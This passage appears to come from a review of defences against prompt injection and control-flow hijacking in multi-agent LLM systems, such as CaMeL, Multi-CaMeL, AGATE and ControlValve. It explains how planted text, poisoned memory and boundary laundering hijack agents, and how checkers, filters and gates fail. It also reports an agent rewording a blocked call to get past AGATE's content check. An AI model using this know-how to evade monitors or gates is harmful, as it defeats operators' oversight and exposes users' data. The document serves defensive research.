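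Keeping the word "unverified" in the text isn't enough, though, because some monitors ignored it. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions when nobody claimed authorisation and 99% when the note made an openly unverified claim. Qwen2.5-14B responded to the label but also refused every safe request that carried it. Even when Hu used a better summariser that kept the wording 98% of the time, the monitors approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions. Hu concludes that a system should attach a claim's verification status as structured data, separate from the prose that models rewrite.

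*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a scheme of this kind, which stores a claim's source and evidence separately from its wording. Over five stages, claims kept their meaning better and gathered fewer unsupported details than when agents passed on text alone. The scheme doesn't verify or block claims, so another component still has to act on the record.

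Limiting each agent's permissions helps, but it doesn't stop attacks that use only permitted actions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that even an agent fully controlled by an attacker should be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. Of the four widely used frameworks it examined, three had no built-in way to confine an agent and the fourth had only a partial one. But every agent in *OMNI-LEAK* stayed within its permissions. Stopping that theft would require restricting what can pass from one permitted action to the next.

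### The conflict between safety and usefulness

Some defences have a model check whether each message between agents serves the user's goal. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) showed that hijacking attacks can get past these checks even when advanced models perform them.

They argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in a multi-agent system. A checker that allowed only the steps the user had foreseen would block genuine repairs, but one that allowed anything likely to help would also allow a false repair.

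According to Jha and colleagues, two weaknesses of existing checkers make the conflict worse. The checkers' definitions of a suitable step are brittle, since a step only has to be related to the objective and likely to further it. The checkers also see only part of what has happened, so they may be unable to tell that an error message came from inside a file.

Better visibility would remove the second weakness but not the conflict. In Malla and Siby's shopping test, the user told the agents to look online for a fix and apply it. A checker that knew the advice came from a stranger's forum post would still have to decide whether the user wanted that kind of advice.

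ControlValve, the defence that Jha and colleagues propose, generates a graph of permitted calls between agents and enforces it on every run. It also generates rules for each call that take context into account, and needs no worked examples to do so. The design draws on control-flow integrity and on least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. ServiceNow's customers can restrict calls between agents more crudely by manually putting agents in separate teams.

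For a request to summarise a file, the graph might contain no route to the coding agent, so no error report, false or genuine, could lead there. The graph also can't help when an attack follows an ordinary route, such as looking up a record and then sending an email. Protection then depends on the rules for individual calls. ControlValve therefore has to monitor every call between agents, and a company has to trust that the generated graph and rules match what the user wanted.

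### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues instead limit what an agent can treat as an instruction. They start from CaMeL, the defence that failed in their Slack demonstration even though all three agents were running it. CaMeL splits an agent into two models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never receives what the tools return. A second model processes the untrusted material and has no tools.

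The protection ends where one agent instructs another, and Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They consider systems in which agents call other agents as tools, arranged in a tree. If such a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted content, it lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a call to another. It has two cases:

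1. The agent that reads the untrusted content has a sub-agent. Some request will then lead it to put what it read into the sub-agent's instructions.
2. The agent has only a parent. It returns the content to the parent, and some request will lead the parent to put that content into a second instruction to the same agent.

The proof shows that some request exposes the system, not that every request does.

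The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff between agents two channels. One carries an instruction in plain language, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries values from tools, which the planning model can refer to by name but can't read. An interpreter, the program that runs the plans, tracks where each value came from and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the Slack case, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied content to a colleague. The planted text would be in that content, where it could no longer change the plan, and the content would carry a record of its origin.

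To test this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, Slack and travel. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides the tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The table shows how often 949 attacks succeeded against each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
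| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting the agents individually stopped all but about nine of the 4,745 attacks, going by the percentages. Those nine all used boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them too. Boundary laundering may matter more in practice than this count suggests, because the attacks came from a single-agent benchmark and were not designed to target the boundary between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results are no evidence of whether Multi-CaMeL works.

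Using CaMeL in each agent also stopped the *OMNI-LEAK* attack in all five attempts with GPT-5.2. Five attempts are weak evidence. The design is a better reason to expect protection, because the database agent finishes its plan before it reads the planted text, so the text can't add a query on the private table.

Multi-CaMeL lowers task success on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Over 112 tasks, its average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL in individual agents, though the difference could be due to chance for any one model. Individual CaMeL had already lowered success by 21.6 points, so a company with no such defence would lose about 25 points in total by adopting Multi-CaMeL. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points.

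Most of the failures occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data and couldn't add a step if the job turned out to need one. Jha and colleagues describe this conflict, and the results give a rough estimate of how many tasks fail because of it. That number seems to fall as models get better at planning ahead.

Multi-CaMeL works only if it can see where every value came from and if the user's request, the tool descriptions and its own interpreter can be trusted. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that defences of this type assume tools behave as their interfaces describe. The interpreter also has a known gap, since it can label a value as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition. The design covers only agents arranged in a tree, not agents that share a memory or communicate as peers.

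Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an approved plan runs or corrupt the values the plan uses. CaMeL can apply policies about who may receive which data, but the researchers tested it without these policies. Preventing a hijack from adding an email therefore doesn't by itself stop an email already in the plan from going to the wrong person.

CaMeL's principle may not work as well for other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted it to agents that run commands on a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks across five models. However, *INFUSE* tested a simplified gate rather than the full CaMeL system, and it limits its conclusion to that version.

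### Checking permission and origin at each action

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between agents and their tools without restricting how the agents plan. The gate checks whether someone with authority has approved an action and, separately, whether the data in it may go where the agent is sending it. An approval counts only if it comes from the operator's settings or from the approval function of the software that runs the agent. An approval from that function covers one exact set of parameters and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses, whereas the operator's settings can allow a tool in general. To check the data, AGATE stores fragments of what the agents have read and looks for them in later calls. No language model takes part in the decision, so the gate can't follow instructions planted in text.

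In one test, a file in the agent's memory falsely stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator hadn't approved any tools in advance, AGATE denied the refund because it doesn't count text in a file as approval. If the operator had broadly approved the refund tool, the request would have passed this check, leaving only the data check.

The data check is easier to evade. In a mailbox task, AGATE blocked a call that carried material from an untrusted source. The agent rewrote the parameters, and a later call to a simulated permanent-deletion tool went through. The check also blocks legitimate work, because a copied paragraph looks the same whether the agent is editing a report or leaking one. Six of 11 harmless file tasks triggered at least one denial, and five of the eight denials were for legitimate reuse of content.

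The number of attacks AGATE prevents is unknown. In early rounds, the agent made the targeted call in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record, and in two of the 12 on a platform where it could block. But in those rounds, only the first platform received the instruction that brought the attack material into the agent's context, so the second might have done well even without a gate.

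AGATE needs access to each call before it runs and to whatever the agents read earlier. In one deployment, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the records did not include it. AGATE must also treat the operator's settings, the approval function and the adapters that connect it to the agent software as trusted. Zhang and colleagues leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work, but the mailbox case shows that an agent can evade the content check by rewording a call.

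*Conflux* (2026) tracks people instead of text fragments. It allows an action only if everyone whose content influenced the decision has permission for that action. Under this rule, the ServiceNow theft should have failed, because the user who wrote the planted text couldn't read the restricted ticket. Applied strictly, the rule would also limit an agent that had read a stranger's email to actions the stranger was allowed to take, so *Conflux* adds extensions to make the rule usable.

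### Signed messages and filters between agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested four defences on its six-agent system, first separately and then together. The first signs each message and attaches a record of the agents that contributed to it. The second filters each agent's inputs and outputs. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires, and the fourth monitors for unusual communication patterns. The table shows how often attacks succeeded by each route.

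| Defence | From the user | Through tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence left at least one route almost as open as before, which is a good reason to combine them. But some of the details are hard to accept, such as the finding that attacks between agents succeeded just as often with the filters as without, even though the filters examine every message between agents.

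The result for signed messages is also puzzling. The paper credits signing with stopping three of the four types of attack between agents. The fourth, which buries an agent's instructions under long messages, succeeded 28% of the time before any defence. If signing had no effect on it, the average for the four types would be at least 7%, but the paper reports 2.8%. The paper also gives a combined success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the rates in the last row of the table average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

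Signing has a more basic limit. In a review of attacks and safeguards, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that a signature can establish where something came from but not that it is safe. A file agent that faithfully relays a false error report would sign it with a valid key. Signing should therefore stop forged messages, but not the faithful relaying of false ones, which control-flow hijacking depends on. The attached record could help with those if the receiving agent or another component used it to decide what to trust.

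Tool limits are the most dependable of the four defences, because software outside the model enforces them and an agent can't override it. The architecture as a whole requires access to every message and a baseline for normal communication. It also depends on the signing keys, the filter's classifier and the detector being trustworthy. The researchers wrote 50 texts for each type of attack and refined them against the agents' original instructions, but not against the four defences.

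### Attackers who adjust to the defence

The tests of Multi-CaMeL and of the six-agent architecture both used fixed sets of attacks, which tends to make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks against ten single-agent defences and often found much higher success rates than fixed benchmarks had shown. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of AutoDojo's adapted ones. Some defences still gave protection, especially those that enforce rules outside the model.

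*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks raised success rates from near zero to over 90% against defences that rely on the model's own reading of the text. The paper itself tested a defence outside the model, and attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The test was small and covered only one defence, and the paper lists CaMeL as future work.

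Multi-CaMeL and AGATE's approval check may therefore hold up better than filters, since an attacker can't defeat either with more persuasive wording alone. An attacker would more likely look for values that the interpreter labels wrongly or tools that the gate doesn't cover. In the literature Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, researchers had directly assessed only 278 of 660 claimed pairings of a safeguard with an attack, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32 of them.

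### Containment and recovery

Stopping an attack partway through doesn't repair the damage already done. Containment limits further damage, for example by isolating a deceived agent or withdrawing its permissions. Recovery means finding and reversing the changes that remain. Full recovery is usually impossible when data has been stolen. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't retrieve social security numbers from an attacker's mailbox.

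Altered memory is easier to reach but still hard to repair. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Planted instructions stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the intended harm in 50.3%. The researchers then asked the agent to clean up a separate copy of each poisoned memory. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed the planted instruction and kept everything it was supposed to keep.

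These agents only had to clean their own memories. In a chain, another agent may have copied the instruction into a summary, a plan or a shared file before anyone noticed it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), summaries, search indexes and copies can all bring deleted content back. The poisoned files in *Share-Borne AI Virus* could do the same.

Marking a record as invalid may not be enough either. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with an old company policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies to the agent, one only after its settings were changed. These two systems ranked the old policy first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A check on the old policy's origin would have passed it, because no attacker had written anything.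 Shen and colleagues built a guard that instead checks whether a record is still valid each time an agent reads it.

Yang and colleagues say a full recovery would require identifying everything derived from the planted text, revoking any authority that agents had passed on, repairing the stored information and then verifying that the system was secure again. Few defences attempt this. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 try to prevent attacks, 141 detect them and 48 contain them. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two support the wider response after an incident.

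The first of those steps depends on provenance, so a record kept for blocking attacks can also guide the clean-up. AGATE stores its decisions alongside a log of what the agents did, and in all 63 test scenarios the researchers could rebuild the same graph of events from that log. The log can still be incomplete, though. In the 53 scenarios with a known sequence of stages, it contained 87 to 89% of the expected stages. Some of the missing stages never happened because the agent had refused, but others were outside what AGATE could observe, and an investigator working only from the log could miss any copies made in them.
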